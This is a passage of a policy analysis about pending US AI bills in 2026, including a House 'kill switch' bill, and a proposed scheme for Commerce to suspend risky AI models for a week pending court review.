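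The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). A separate House bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Congress could combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with the protection Anthropic wants. Commerce could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after a week unless a court extended it. The court would hear the government's evidence in private where necessary, and could extend the suspension even if harm was unlikely, provided the possible harm was large enough. A developer targeted for political reasons would lose a week of sales instead of 45 days, and a dangerous model would be out of use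 while lawyers prepared the case.
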